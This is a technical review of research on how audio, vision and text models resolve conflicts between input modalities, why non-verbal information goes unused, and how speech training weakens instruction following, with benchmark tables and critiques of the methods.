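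$$\text{TDR}=\frac{\text{answers that match the text}}{\text{answers that match the text}+\text{answers that match the audio}}$$

If 20 answers match the text, 78 match the audio and 2 are unusable, the ratio is 20 divided by 98, or 20.4 per cent. A model that always followed the audio would score zero, even if it could not follow the text on request. ALME therefore covers only half of what the paired tests on images measure, and Billa leaves testing the opposite instruction, to follow the text, to later work.

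*When Audio and Text Disagree* (2025) introduced an earlier benchmark, MCR-BENCH, which pairs general sounds, emotional speech and vocal noises with accurate, misleading or irrelevant descriptions. Its main measure is how often adding a description changes the model's answer. Billa reports that this rate can reach 98 per cent for misleading descriptions. Unlike the text dominance ratio, it does not show which source the model followed.

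Billa tested two commercial models and two open ones. The table shows each model's text dominance ratio, then its accuracy with only the recording, only a transcript, or the recording and a correct transcript. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Text dominance ratio | Recording only | Transcript only | Both, in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16.6 | 97.2 | 98.2 | 97.8 |
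| GPT-4o | 23.2 | 92.7 | 98.1 | 98.6 |
| Ultravox v0.6 (8B) | 48.8 | 82.2 | 83.1 | 86.8 |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B | 63.2 | 77.9 | 77.2 | 80.5 |

How often the models followed the transcript also depended on how it had been altered. Gemini followed the transcript on 11.6 per cent of items with a changed adjective, but on 29.2 per cent of items with an added negation, such as "cannot" for "can". The other three models also followed the transcript most often when it contained an added negation.

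### Replacing the recording with its transcript

Billa's main argument depends on a comparison with a cascade, in which Whisper, a speech recognition model, first transcribed the recordings. Gemini and GPT-4o then received Whisper's transcript instead of the sound, along with the altered transcript, and were told which transcript to trust. Gemini's ratio fell from 16.6 to 1.6 per cent and GPT-4o's from 23.2 to 0.9. Both models can therefore follow an instruction to prefer one source when both sources are text. GPT-4o did this better than Gemini, although it did worse when one source was a recording.

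The cascade test left out the 6.7 per cent of items where Whisper got the key word wrong, while the figures for recordings include them. This difference can't explain the gap, because even if the models had followed the text on every one of those items, their ratios on the rest would still be about 10.6 per cent for Gemini and 17.7 per cent for GPT-4o.

The low cascade ratios also give some reassurance about the quality of the items, because if many questions had been faulty, the models should have done badly in the cascade test as well. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the questions, and native speakers checked them in only three of the eight languages. One speaker per language checked 40 items each in English, Japanese and Portuguese, and found 97.5, 92.5 and 90 per cent of them valid.

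A model may also rely on the transcript because it cannot make out the spoken word. The audio-only scores give a rough idea of how much this could matter. A model that guesses between two choices is right half the time, so Gemini's 2.8 per cent error rate suggests that it could not make out the key word in about 5.6 per cent of recordings. If it followed the text on all of those and the audio on the rest, its ratio would be 5.6 per cent, a third of the actual figure.

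The same calculation gives 14.6 per cent for GPT-4o, 35.6 per cent for Ultravox and 44.2 per cent for Qwen2-Audio. Each model's actual ratio is higher than its estimate, but mishearing could account for a much larger share of the ratio in these three weaker models than in Gemini. The estimate probably overstates the effect of mishearing for Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio, because they make about as many mistakes when given only a transcript.

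Billa concludes that the models extract the information from the recording but cannot weigh it properly against text, and calls this a problem of "arbitration accessibility". Another possible explanation is that a model recognises "three" well enough to choose it when nothing contradicts it, but not confidently enough to reject a transcript that is right about every other word. Replacing the recording with Whisper's transcript changes the form of the evidence and removes this uncertainty, so the cascade comparison cannot separate the two effects.

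Clearer recordings should help if uncertainty is the main problem. When Billa replaced all the recordings with synthetic speech, GPT-4o's ratio fell to 19.0 per cent, while Gemini's stayed about the same, at 16.8 per cent. The ratios of the two open models rose slightly, perhaps because they were trained mainly on natural speech.

### Differences between languages

Three of the four models followed the text more often in Arabic, Japanese and Chinese than in the European languages. Qwen2-Audio did the reverse, which Billa suggests may reflect its training data. The table shows the text dominance ratio in per cent.

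| Language | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | Ultravox | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8.1 | 11.3 | 39.2 | 69.2 |
| German | 11.3 | 13.6 | 48.5 | 63.6 |
| French | 12.6 | 19.8 | 47.7 | 71.0 |
| Italian | 8.9 | 21.4 | 40.1 | 70.4 |
| Portuguese | 10.3 | 21.9 | 49.4 | 71.5 |
| Arabic | 19.9 | 25.1 | 53.8 | 50.4 |
| Japanese | 30.2 | 30.2 | 55.1 | 51.8 |
| Chinese | 31.8 | 42.8 | 57.6 | 56.2 |

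Speech recognition errors seem to explain much of this pattern for GPT-4o but not for Gemini. GPT-4o's accuracy on recordings alone was 96.3 per cent in English and 86.0 in Chinese. By the calculation above, that difference could account for about 21 of the 32 points between its ratios in the two languages. Gemini scored 97.7 per cent in English and 96.2 in Chinese, which would account for only 3 of its 24 points. Testing Gemini's speech recognition in Chinese would therefore reveal few errors, even though the model follows an incorrect transcript in nearly a third of conflicts.

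### Changing how the prompt describes the transcript

Billa then tried four prompts on Gemini, using 14,369 English and Japanese items. The first was the ordinary warning that the transcript may contain errors. Of the other three, one described the transcript as deliberately corrupted, one told the model to ignore it completely, and one told the model to transcribe the recording and answer from its own transcription.

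| Prompt | English | Japanese | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript may contain errors | 8.1 | 30.2 | 19.0 |
| Transcript deliberately corrupted | 2.0 | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Ignore the transcript | 3.8 | 12.3 | 7.9 |
| Transcribe first | 19.2 | 47.4 | 33.0 |

Calling the transcript corrupted cut the ratio by 80 per cent and nearly closed the gap between English and Japanese. Billa infers that describing the text as unreliable works better than telling the model to ignore it, and recommends this wording for system prompts when the speech should take priority.

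The two-choice format may make that result look better than it is, because a model told that the transcript is deliberately wrong can choose the other answer without using the recording. Billa reports results for this prompt only on altered transcripts. Most transcripts in a real product are correct, so a developer would also need to know whether the prompt makes the model reject correct ones.

The rise to 33.0 per cent when Gemini had to transcribe first is surprising, because the cascade also works from a transcription and had almost eliminated the problem. Billa argues that transcribing makes the model rely more on text, but the prompts suggest some simpler possibilities. The transcribe-first prompt dropped the explicit instruction to answer from what the model hears, and Gemini may have taken "your transcription" to mean the transcript it had been given. The standard system prompt also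 allowed only a short structured reply that began with the answer. If it applied here, Gemini had nowhere to write a transcription before choosing.

### Training the adapter or the language model

Billa's fine-tuning experiment used Ultravox, whose adapter is easy to train separately from its language model. Billa trained only the adapter in one version and applied LoRA to the language model in the other. Half the training examples had a conflicting transcript and half had a correct one. The conflicts involved only numbers and adjectives, so Billa could test the models on 29,263 items with other kinds of changes.

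| Version of Ultravox | Text dominance ratio | Accuracy, recording only | Accuracy, both in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.4 | 80.1 | 85.3 |
| Adapter trained | 75.9 | 53.8 | 84.5 |
| Language model trained with LoRA | 25.5 | 56.3 | 86.2 |

Training the adapter made the model follow the text more often, even though the training rewarded it for following the audio. Billa suggests that the new adapter produced vectors unlike those the frozen language model had learned to process, so the model relied on the text instead. Because LoRA had the opposite effect, Billa concludes that whether the model follows the text or the audio depends more on the language model than on the adapter.

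But both versions became much worse at answering from a recording alone, scoring close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. This is enough to explain the adapter version's result, since a model that has lost most of its ability to use the recording will follow the text.

The LoRA version could barely answer from recordings alone, yet it chose the audio's answer in about three quarters of conflicts. Billa thinks it became better at choosing between sources but worse at understanding audio by itself. ALME's prompts could also explain the result, because items with a conflicting transcript include a warning that it may be incorrect, while items with a correct transcript do not. If the training examples used the same prompts, the model could have learned to reject the transcript's answer whenever the warning appeared, without using the audio. Adding the warning to items with correct transcripts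 would test this.

The improvement was also limited to some languages. With LoRA, the ratio fell to between 7.6 and 13.9 per cent in the five European languages but stayed between 48.5 and 54.2 per cent in Arabic, Japanese and Chinese.

### The order of the sources and the model's internal activations

ALME's prompts place the recording before the transcript, so a model that favours whatever comes last would appear to favour text. Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wins the Conflict?*, tested both orders on ALME items with newly synthesised speech. Qwen2-Audio chose the text's answer 70 to 71 per cent of the time when the transcript came last, and 47 to 50 per cent when the recording came last. Ultravox favoured the text in either order. On the original ALME items, Qwen2-Audio also chose the second answer option 63.6 per cent of the time.

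Cho and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models. They identified the components that mattered most for answering from text and replaced their activations at the transcript's positions with average values. On items with a changed adjective, Qwen2-Audio then chose the audio's answer 82 per cent of the time, up from 33, and Ultravox 92 per cent, up from 37. Both models had therefore received the spoken word in a form they could use. Cho and colleagues conclude that the text pathway actively suppresses the audio. But disabling the components that process a transcript is similar to deleting the transcript, and the models could already answer most questions from the recording alone.

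Cho and colleagues propose a remedy called back-patching, which requires no training. It runs the model once, copies the recording's activations from a late layer into an earlier one, and runs the model again from there. Across eight languages, this raised the share of answers that matched the audio from 30 to 46 per cent in Qwen2-Audio and from 41 to 48 per cent in Ultravox. The researchers treat 50 per cent as the ideal balance between audio and transcript. But a model would also score 50 per cent by guessing, so these figures alone don't show whether the models became more balanced or just more confused.

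A later attempt to reproduce the back-patching repair failed. In *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict*, Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 300 English ALME items with a different speech synthesiser. The original problem reappeared, with Qwen2-Audio following the text on 79.3 per cent of the items even though its accuracy from the audio alone was 90.8 per cent. Back-patching corrected 14 answers but made 12 correct ones wrong. Banerjee and colleagues do not take this as evidence against the original finding, because the best layers to patch may depend on the recordings.

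Banerjee and colleagues' main experiments concern tone of voice and speaker identity. *When Text Misleads* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also found, in this area, that audio models chose the transcript's misleading interpretation in roughly 30 to 40 per cent of conflicts. In one of their experiments, Banerjee and colleagues reduced Qwen2-Audio's reliance on a false written claim by blocking the route through which the claim influenced later words. This worked when the model wrote its own answer but not when it chose from a list. ALME only has models choose from lists, so it could miss remedies that would help in ordinary conversation.

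### When sound, picture and caption conflict

Video adds a third source of information. Chen, Chakka and colleagues (2025), in *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others*, collected 658 short videos that show what is making the sound, such as a ringing church bell. They made a mismatched copy of each by replacing the soundtrack, for example with a barking dog. For every video, the model had to classify the visual content and the sound separately. The next table gives accuracy in per cent.

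| Model | Picture, matched | Picture, mismatched | Sound, matched | Sound, mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.9 | 95.3 | 60.4 | 25.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96.7 | 91.9 | 57.2 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 92.9 | 83.7 | 57.4 | 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 76.7 | 58.7 | 46.6 | 25.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, fine-tuned | 94.7 | 94.4 | 88.1 | 79.8 |

The models answered questions about the picture fairly well whatever the soundtrack, but did much worse on questions about the sound when the picture did not match it. Even the scores for matched videos overstate how well the models use sound. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B named the "sound" correctly in 54.4 per cent of videos when the soundtrack was silenced, more often than when it was present. It must have been inferring the sound from the picture.

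Chen and colleagues then added a false caption, such as "Vehicle" for a video without one, to the matched videos. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's accuracy fell from 76.7 to 37.8 per cent on questions about the picture and from 46.6 to 12.0 per cent on questions about the sound. The drop in percentage points was slightly larger for pictures (38.9 against 34.6), but the model lost about three quarters of its correct answers about sound, compared with half for pictures. Unlike ALME's prompt, this one did not warn that the text might be wrong, so part of the drop may reflect reasonable reliance on the caption.

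The fine-tuned model in the table learned from videos with matched and mismatched soundtracks, again with LoRA. Its accuracy on sounds in mismatched videos rose from 25.2 to 79.8 per cent. Unlike Ultravox, it also became better at using sound alone. When all the frames were black, its accuracy on questions about sound rose from 33.7 to 82.5 per cent. The difference may be because each mismatched video came with two questions that had different answers, so the model could not succeed by always rejecting the same source.

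Some of the improvement depended on the model having trained on the sound classes it was tested on. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues trained the model on half of the classes and tested it on the rest. Accuracy on mismatched sounds rose from 24.6 to 55.1 per cent, a smaller gain than when the model trained on all the classes.

The training taught the model to separate sound from picture but included no false captions. It also protected answers about sound from such captions much less than answers about the picture. With a false caption present, the fine-tuned model scored 91.9 per cent on questions about the picture, almost as high as without one. On questions about the sound, it scored only 28.6 per cent, compared with 88.1 per cent without the caption.

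### Speech models from 2026

Newer models have replaced all four that Billa tested. The two later studies that reuse ALME's items rely mainly on Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox, so they don't show whether the gap between audio and text has narrowed in current systems.

Some newer models handle speech almost as well as text when the two don't conflict. *Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* (2026) compares spoken conversations in ten languages with transcripts of the same conversations. When transcripts replaced all the speech, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 6.4 points higher, Gemini 3.8 Flash 4.4 points higher and Qwen3.8 Omni 1.4 points lower. But a model that understands speech well may still not follow it when a text disagrees, as Gemini 2.0 Flash's results on ALME show.

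*Beyond Text-Dominance* (Yan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest test of conflicts in newer models. Ten models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-Omni, received a sentence, an image and a sound, each about something different, and were asked what the example was mainly about. Most models preferred the image. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it 72 per cent of the time and the text 7 per cent. But when the choice was between text and sound, all ten favoured the text.

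Yan and colleagues did not tell the models which source to use, so these results describe a default preference rather than a failure to follow an instruction. Most of the sounds were also things like birdsong and traffic. Speech already consists of words, but a model has to identify these sounds and put them into words before it can compare them with a sentence.

A multimodal model may make errors because it favours spoken words over other sounds in the same recording. *One Waveform, Two Stories* (2026) uses recordings in which a speaker makes a claim about the background sounds. When the claim contradicted the sounds instead of fitting them, Qwen3-Omni's accuracy on three sets of questions fell from 89.0 to 79.3 per cent, from 83.0 to 39.8 and from 99.7 to 58.4. The model had no written transcript, so a preference for text over audio cannot explain these errors.

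## Information about voice and appearance that the model holds but does not use

A speech recording contains the speaker's words, tone and voice. A photograph shows textures and distances as well as nameable objects. Multimodal models generally handle the words and the names of objects better than the rest. Billa (2026), in *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding*, argues that the other information also reaches the language model, but that the model cannot use it because it learned from text how to process its input.

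Researchers use the term "modality collapse" in several ways. In *Can VLMs Actually See and Read?*, Sim, Zhang and colleagues apply it to vision-language models that rely on text and ignore the image. Billa, who created the ALME benchmark, uses the term to mean that information about voice or appearance degrades or stagnates as it passes through a model trained mainly on text.

### A receiver built for another kind of signal

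Suppose a signal lamp can be bright or dim, and red or green. The four combinations stand for four equally common messages, so each flash carries 2 bits of information. The receiver was designed for white lamps, so it scores each message by brightness alone. It gets only 1 bit, which narrows the four messages to two, and cannot distinguish between those two. The colour still reaches the receiver, and a simple filter could detect it every time.

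*Information-Theoretic Foundations of Mismatched Decoding* (Scarlett, Guillén i Fàbregas and colleagues, 2020) surveys the theory of receivers with a fixed scoring rule that may not suit the signal. An example is a radio receiver that relies on a wrong estimate of how the channel distorts transmissions.

One standard measure of what a mismatched receiver can extract is the generalised mutual information, or GMI. For a message *X*, a received signal *Y* and a scoring rule *q*, *Bit-Interleaved Coded Modulation Revisited* (2008) defines it as

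$$I_{\text{GMI}}=\sup_{s>0}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{q(X,Y)^s}{\sum_{x'}p(x')\,q(x',Y)^s}\right]$$

The numerator is the score of the true message, and the denominator is the average score of all possible messages, weighted by how common they are. The exponent *s* rescales the scores and is chosen to give the largest result. In the lamp example, the receiver gives a score of 1 to the two messages with the right brightness and 0 to the others. The average is 0.5, so the GMI is log<sub>2</sub>(1/0.5), or 1 bit.

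In Billa's account, the language model is the receiver, and its scoring rule is the probability it assigns to each next token. Speech and image vectors are the unfamiliar signal, and a linear probe corresponds to the colour filter.

### The bound and its assumptions

Billa's main bound compares the GMI for speech or image vectors (*M*) with the GMI for text vectors (*T*):

$$\big|\text{GMI}_M-\text{GMI}_T\big|\le\left(1+e^{LD}\right)L\;\mathbb{E}\big[W_1(P_M,P_T)\big]$$

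*L*, the model's sensitivity, is the most that a token's log-probability can change when the vectors move by one unit. *D* is the greatest distance between two vectors that occur in practice. *P<sub>M</sub>* and *P<sub>T</sub>* are the distributions of the two kinds of vector for a given prompt and correct next token. *W*<sub>1</sub>, the Wasserstein distance, is the smallest average distance that the vectors in one distribution would have to move to reproduce the other. 𝔼 averages this distance over prompts and tokens.

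The bound requires *L* and *D* to be finite. It also assumes that the same prompts and correct tokens occur equally often in both settings, as when a model processes a sentence once as speech and once as text.

If speech vectors matched text vectors exactly, the model would extract the same information from both. The log-probability of the correct token can change by up to *L* for each unit of distance between them. The competing scores in the GMI can change too, and the exponential term accounts for averaging them before taking the logarithm. Billa therefore expects a greater distance from text to cause a greater loss.

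The bound supports this only weakly. It limits how much the GMI can change, but the GMI need not change at all, and any change could be a gain. The limit is also too high to rule anything out. With the smallest values Billa reports, about 20 for the first factor and 13.4 for *L* times the distance, the bound allows the GMI to change by up to about 270 units. But Billa restricts the log-probabilities to a range that spans only 12.4 units even for a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens, which already prevents the GMI from changing by more than about 25. Billa acknowledges that the bound is uninformative for speech but considers it informative for images, although the value of 13.4 comes from an image model.

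The argument is especially doubtful for tone of voice, which a transcript does not record. If speech vectors became identical to those of the transcript, the bound would be zero, but the model could then infer emotion only from the words. The speech vectors must differ somewhat from the transcript's to carry information about tone.

Billa's definition of GMI also differs from the classical one. It compares the true signal with other signals that have the same correct answer, whereas the classical definition draws the alternatives independently of the answer. Since the average of a logarithm is never greater than the logarithm of the average, Billa's version can never be above zero, and it gives 0 bits in the lamp example instead of 1. Drawing the alternatives independently would fix the definition, and the bound would still hold with *s* set to 1. Even then, the GMI would not be the absolute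 ceiling that Billa describes. Scarlett and colleagues treat it as a rate that one kind of random code can achieve, and show that other codes can do better.

### Probes at four points in the model

The experiments don't depend on the bound. Billa trained linear probes on activations from two speech models and three vision models, taken from the encoder, the adapter, the language model's 16th layer and its final layer. The speech probes classified speech by word (50 classes), speaker (40) or emotion (6). The image probes classified images by object category (69 classes). The table shows their accuracy in per cent.

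| Model and attribute | Encoder | Adapter | Layer 16 | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultravox, word | 42.2 | 27.9 | 57.0 | 53.5 |
| Ultravox, speaker | 72.1 | 60.5 | 62.8 | 55.6 |
| Ultravox, emotion | 67.9 | 62.1 | 60.3 | 55.7 |
| Qwen2-Audio, word | 27.0 | 24.2 | 50.6 | 47.1 |
| Qwen2-Audio, speaker | 98.0 | 96.1 | 66.5 | 58.9 |
| Qwen2-Audio, emotion | 86.6 | 87.4 | 88.0 | 87.7 |
| Prismatic with DINOv2, object | 79.5 | 79.2 | 79.4 | 79.2 |
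| Prismatic with SigLIP, object | 81.3 | 80.4 | 81.1 | 81.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5, object | 78.4 | 77.0 | 79.3 | 80.8 |

At Ultravox's final layer, the probe identified the speaker 55.6 per cent of the time, 22 times the chance rate of 2.5 per cent. In the Prismatic model with DINOv2, an image encoder trained without captions, the probe identified the object 55 times as often as chance. These multiples depend heavily on the number of categories. When Billa grouped the objects into 12 broader categories, accuracy in the same model rose to 83.9 per cent, which is only 10 times chance.

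The accuracy of the word probes rose by 92 per cent in Ultravox and 95 per cent in Qwen2-Audio between the adapter and the final layer, while the accuracy of the speaker probes fell by 8 and 39 per cent respectively. Billa attributes this difference to a scoring rule that can make good use only of directions learned from text.

The language model can't have added information about which word the speaker said, so it must have rearranged what the adapter supplied into a form that a linear probe could decode more easily. Part of the fall in speaker accuracy may likewise reflect a change in form rather than a loss of information. Probe accuracy did not fall for all non-verbal information. In Qwen2-Audio, it stayed almost constant for emotion and rose from 94.6 to 96.5 per cent for environmental sounds.

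Billa says that sensitivity multiplied by distance ranks the models by how much they lose, but the full results show the reverse order for the two speech models. Billa attributes the 39 per cent loss to Ultravox, which has the highest product, 162. In the full results, Qwen2-Audio has that loss and a product of 19.1, while Ultravox lost 8 per cent on the same recordings.

### Changing the image encoder

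The two Prismatic models have the same adapter design, language model and training procedure but different encoders. SigLIP learned to match images with captions, which should make its vectors more like text, while DINOv2 learned from images alone. The encoders also differ in their training data, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of captions.

Object accuracy rose by 1.9 per cent between the adapter and the final layer with SigLIP and did not change with DINOv2. All three probes also improved in LLaVA, whose CLIP encoder learned from captions too. Billa then tested visual attributes that captions usually leave out. Accuracy rose by 8.2 per cent with SigLIP and 3.4 per cent with DINOv2 for the number of objects, by 4.5 and 1.3 per cent for object size, and by 4.8 and 4.7 per cent for how widely the objects were spread across the image.

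According to Billa, encoders like SigLIP avoid the later loss by discarding visual information that does not correspond to text. These probes do not show this, since the two encoders' accuracy at the adapter differed by at most 1 percentage point on each of the three attributes. SigLIP may discard finer details, such as texture, but Billa did not test them.

The product of sensitivity and distance also gives the wrong order here, at 53.7 with SigLIP and 20.2 with DINOv2. The distance from text was almost the same (47.9 and 50.4), but the language model was nearly three times as sensitive to SigLIP's vectors. Billa interprets this higher sensitivity as a better response to text-like input, so a higher product can accompany either a loss or an improvement.

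### Removing directions unlike text

Billa tested whether the language model needs the unfamiliar part of its input. For each direction, Billa divided the variance of text vectors by the variance of the adapter's output. For example, a direction with a variance of 2 for text vectors and 10 for image vectors would score 0.2. Billa classed directions that scored below 0.5 as modality-specific and removed them while the model was running.

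In the Prismatic model with DINOv2, 53 of the 100 main directions were modality-specific, and they held 71 per cent of the variance across the 100. Removing them lowered the model's loss, the average negative log-probability of the correct tokens, by 11.1 per cent, so its predictions improved. Removing the other 47 changed the loss by less than 0.1 per cent. Removing 53 of the 100 at random lowered it by 5.1 per cent, about what one would expect if half of those removed were modality-specific.

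The effects were much smaller in the speech models. Removing 11 directions that held 64 per cent of the variance reduced Ultravox's loss by 1.4 per cent. In Qwen2-Audio, five directions held 97.6 per cent of the variance, but removing them reduced the loss by only 0.1 per cent.

Billa concludes that the modality-specific directions act as noise. This appears true for predicting the target text, but Billa did not measure how removing these directions affected answers about a voice or a texture. Removing information about a speaker's accent could make transcription easier but also make the speaker impossible to recognise.

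### Training a speech model to name emotions

Emotion in Ultravox provides the clearest evidence of unused information, because Billa tested both the model's answers and how well a probe on its final layer could identify the emotion. The recordings came from CREMA-D, in which 91 actors say 12 fixed sentences in six emotional tones. The probe was right 55.7 per cent of the time. When asked to choose from the six emotions, Ultravox was right only 17.3 per cent of the time, close to the 16.7 per cent expected from guessing. It usually answered "neutral".

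Billa then used LoRA to train the language model to name the emotion, leaving the encoder and adapter unchanged. The model's accuracy rose to 61.8 per cent on 1,002 held-out recordings. The probe's accuracy rose much less, from 55.7 to 63.2 per cent, so most of the model's improvement came from using information that was already present.

The effect was specific to emotion. Probe accuracy for speaker identity was 13.7 per cent before the model learned to name emotions and 13.5 per cent after. Both figures are well above chance, which is about 1.1 per cent with 91 speakers, although Billa describes them as chance. The model therefore held some information about the speakers both before and after training.

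The test may overstate how well the new skill would transfer to other speech, because the held-out set, though balanced by emotion, may share actors and sentences with the training set. Billa claims that a text-centred objective would have left the model insensitive to emotion, but the results compare only the original model and the one trained on emotion.

### Judging emotion from words and from tone

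*Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested how models judge emotion when words and tone give different cues. Its benchmark, LISTEN, contains 7,939 multiple-choice questions. Some recordings pair neutral words, such as "It's eleven o'clock", with an emotional tone. In others, the words and tone match, or they conflict, as in sarcasm. The rest are sounds without words, such as laughs and sighs.

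The table gives accuracy in per cent for the five models that accept audio. When the words are neutral, the correct answer is the emotion in the speaker's tone.

| Model | Neutral words: recording | Neutral words: recording and transcript | Matching cues: transcript | Matching cues: recording | Sounds without words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.9 | 41.7 | 38.8 | 37.6 | 15.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.6 | 24.6 | 36.6 | 30.7 | 18.0 |
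| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 29.3 | 25.3 | 38.7 | 42.4 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 34.0 | 19.8 | 36.4 | 36.6 | 22.7 |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 31.0 | 36.0 | 22.7 |

Adding a neutral transcript only repeated the words already in the recording, yet it reduced accuracy in four of the five models. Qwen2.5-Omni lost the most, at 14.2 points. When the words and tone matched, replacing the transcript with the recording changed accuracy by between −5.9 and +5.0 points, so the models gained little from the voice.

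The models do not ignore tone entirely. Chen and colleagues calculated what each model would score if it gave the same mix of answers but assigned them to recordings at random. If *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of answers that name emotion *i* and *q<sub>i</sub>* the share of recordings that express it, the expected accuracy is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Acc}]=\sum_i p_i q_i$$

For neutral words without a transcript, this gives 12.8 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model actually scored 34.9 per cent, so it must have used some information from the voice.

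The sarcastic recordings gave less clear results. Given both the recording and the transcript, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 42.6 per cent and the other models scored between 36.0 and 39.1. Always choosing the most common emotion would have scored 39.0. The models tended to answer "ridicule" or "frustration" for many different emotions. Chen and colleagues think the models detected the conflict but could not identify the emotion behind it.

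Laughs and sighs contain no words, so a preference for words cannot explain the models' low scores on them. Every model scored below the 32.6 per cent it would have got by always choosing the most common label, and Gemini 2.5 Pro usually answered "neutral". The main results include no human scores, so they do not show how clearly these short sounds express the labelled emotions.

Google and Alibaba have released newer models than those in the table. Billa did not probe any of the five models, so LISTEN does not show whether the missing information was present in their activations.

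### Combining facts from speech, text and diagrams

Models sometimes fail even when they can put everything they hear or see into words. *Compose and Fuse* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested Baichuan-Omni-1.5, Qwen2.5-Omni, MiniCPM-o-2.6 and Phi-4 Multimodal on questions that presented simple facts, such as "Bob is curious", as text, synthetic speech or a diagram. The models could work out the answer by applying a written rule, such as "Curious people are purple", to these facts. Each model answered 1,000 questions for each arrangement of the facts.

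The table shows average accuracy in per cent. The first three columns of figures show the results when all the necessary facts were in one format.

| Facts supplied | Diagram only | Speech only | Text only | All three formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same fact in each format | 81.0 | 79.8 | 96.4 | 90.7 |
| A different sufficient fact in each | 86.0 | 83.9 | 97.0 | 98.7 |
| One useful fact among irrelevant ones | 65.3 | 74.7 | 94.5 | 70.3 |
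| Three facts, all needed | 73.2 | 82.4 | 94.6 | 52.0 |

Extra formats helped when each supplied another way to reach the answer. Repeating the same fact across formats gave better results than speech or a diagram alone, but lower average accuracy than text alone. Accuracy was lowest when the model had to combine one fact from each format. Phi-4 was an exception, scoring 79.1 per cent in this arrangement and 80.0 with only a diagram.

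Spreading a chain of facts across formats also reduced accuracy, by 7.1 to 12.8 points depending on where the last fact appeared. Only that fact was needed to apply the final rule, and the comparison questions left out the earlier facts. So some of the loss may come from the distraction of extra facts rather than from difficulty following a chain.

When the formats supported different answers, Baichuan-Omni's answers most often followed the diagram, Qwen2.5-Omni's most often followed the speech, and the other two models' most often followed the text, so the bias towards text is not universal.

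Wang and colleagues found that three of the models recognised the individual facts almost perfectly. Asking them to list the facts first and then reason from the list substantially improved their answers. In Qwen2.5-Omni, spreading attention more evenly across the input in the first four layers also helped, but the same change in later layers had little effect.

The two-step prompt's success partly fits Billa's account, because listing the facts turns speech and diagrams into text. But the weights stayed the same, so the original scoring rule could use the information once the model had written it down. A limit on what the model can extract while predicting one token may not apply to an answer it develops over several steps.

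### Mismatched decoding or too little relevant training

The speaker probe learned to distinguish 40 particular people, whom the language model would not be expected to identify by name. Its success is therefore weak evidence that the model could use this information, and Billa did not ask the models about speakers. A fairer test would be to ask them whether two recordings come from the same person. The evidence that a model could use information about emotion is stronger, because fine-tuning made Ultravox use it in its answers.

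The bound also does not explain why a model follows the wrong source. An image produces the same encoder vectors whether the user tells the model to consider or ignore it, so the vectors' distance from text cannot explain why the answer fails to change. In the WhatIfVis tests, a steering vector improved control without further training. ALME's conflicts concern spoken words, the part of a recording that text-trained models handle best.

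*A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse* (2025) gives a different explanation, that noisy features from one modality become entangled with useful features from another and mask them. A simpler possibility is that the models have seen too few examples in which tone or texture determines the answer. Ultravox's improvement after emotion training fits this explanation and Billa's equally well.

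Freezing the language model and training only the adapter on a large and varied set of emotional speech could help separate the two explanations. Billa argues that no adapter can make the model sensitive to directions it has never learned to use. But an adapter might learn to convert an angry tone into a vector close to the one for "angry", which the language model can already interpret. If training on enough examples got the model to use tone in this way, a shortage of relevant training would be the better explanation.

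A second experiment could vary the vectors' distance from text while keeping the number of emotion examples and the probe's accuracy the same. If vectors further from text consistently needed more examples to reach the same accuracy, that would support the mismatched-decoder account. If accuracy rose only with the number of examples, regardless of distance, that would point to insufficient data. Training one copy of the model to transcribe the recordings and another to name the emotions would also show whether the improvement depends on the objective or only on training on more emotional speech.

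## How training on speech weakens instruction following

When a speech model built from a text model follows spoken instructions badly, training on speech may have damaged an ability the text model had (catastrophic forgetting). Alternatively, the model may still have the ability but use it less well when the request is spoken (a modality gap). A test with only spoken requests cannot distinguish between these problems.

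Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Modal Knowledge Distillation for Speech Large Language Models*, separated them by testing the text original on typed questions, the speech model on the same typed questions, and the speech model on spoken versions. If *s* is the score for a model and a type of input,

$$\text{forgetting}=s(\text{original, typed})-s(\text{speech model, typed})$$

$$\text{modality gap}=s(\text{speech model, typed})-s(\text{speech model, spoken})$$

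The questions came from VoiceBench, which covers open questions, general knowledge, multiple choice, harmful requests and instructions with constraints that software can check. The table gives the three scores out of 100, in the order above.

| Speech model | Text original | All tasks | Instructions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Omni | Llama 3.1 8B | 81.4 / 74.3 / 37.5 | 76.7 / 51.0 / 14.9 |
| Mini-Omni2 | Qwen2-0.5B | 46.2 / 41.1 / 31.3 | 21.8 / 14.0 / 11.6 |
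| Qwen2-Audio | Qwen-7B-Chat | 68.3 / 64.5 / 55.4 | 35.9 / 33.4 / 26.3 |
| MiniCPM | Qwen2.5-7B | 82.8 / 74.8 / 71.0 | 71.2 / 47.7 / 45.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Qwen2.5-7B | 82.8 / 78.6 / 75.1 | 71.2 / 59.7 / 53.3 |

LLaMA-Omni lost about 7 points overall to forgetting and 37 to the modality gap. It refused 98.5 per cent of harmful requests when they were typed but 11.4 per cent when they were spoken, and this difference accounts for about a third of the modality gap.

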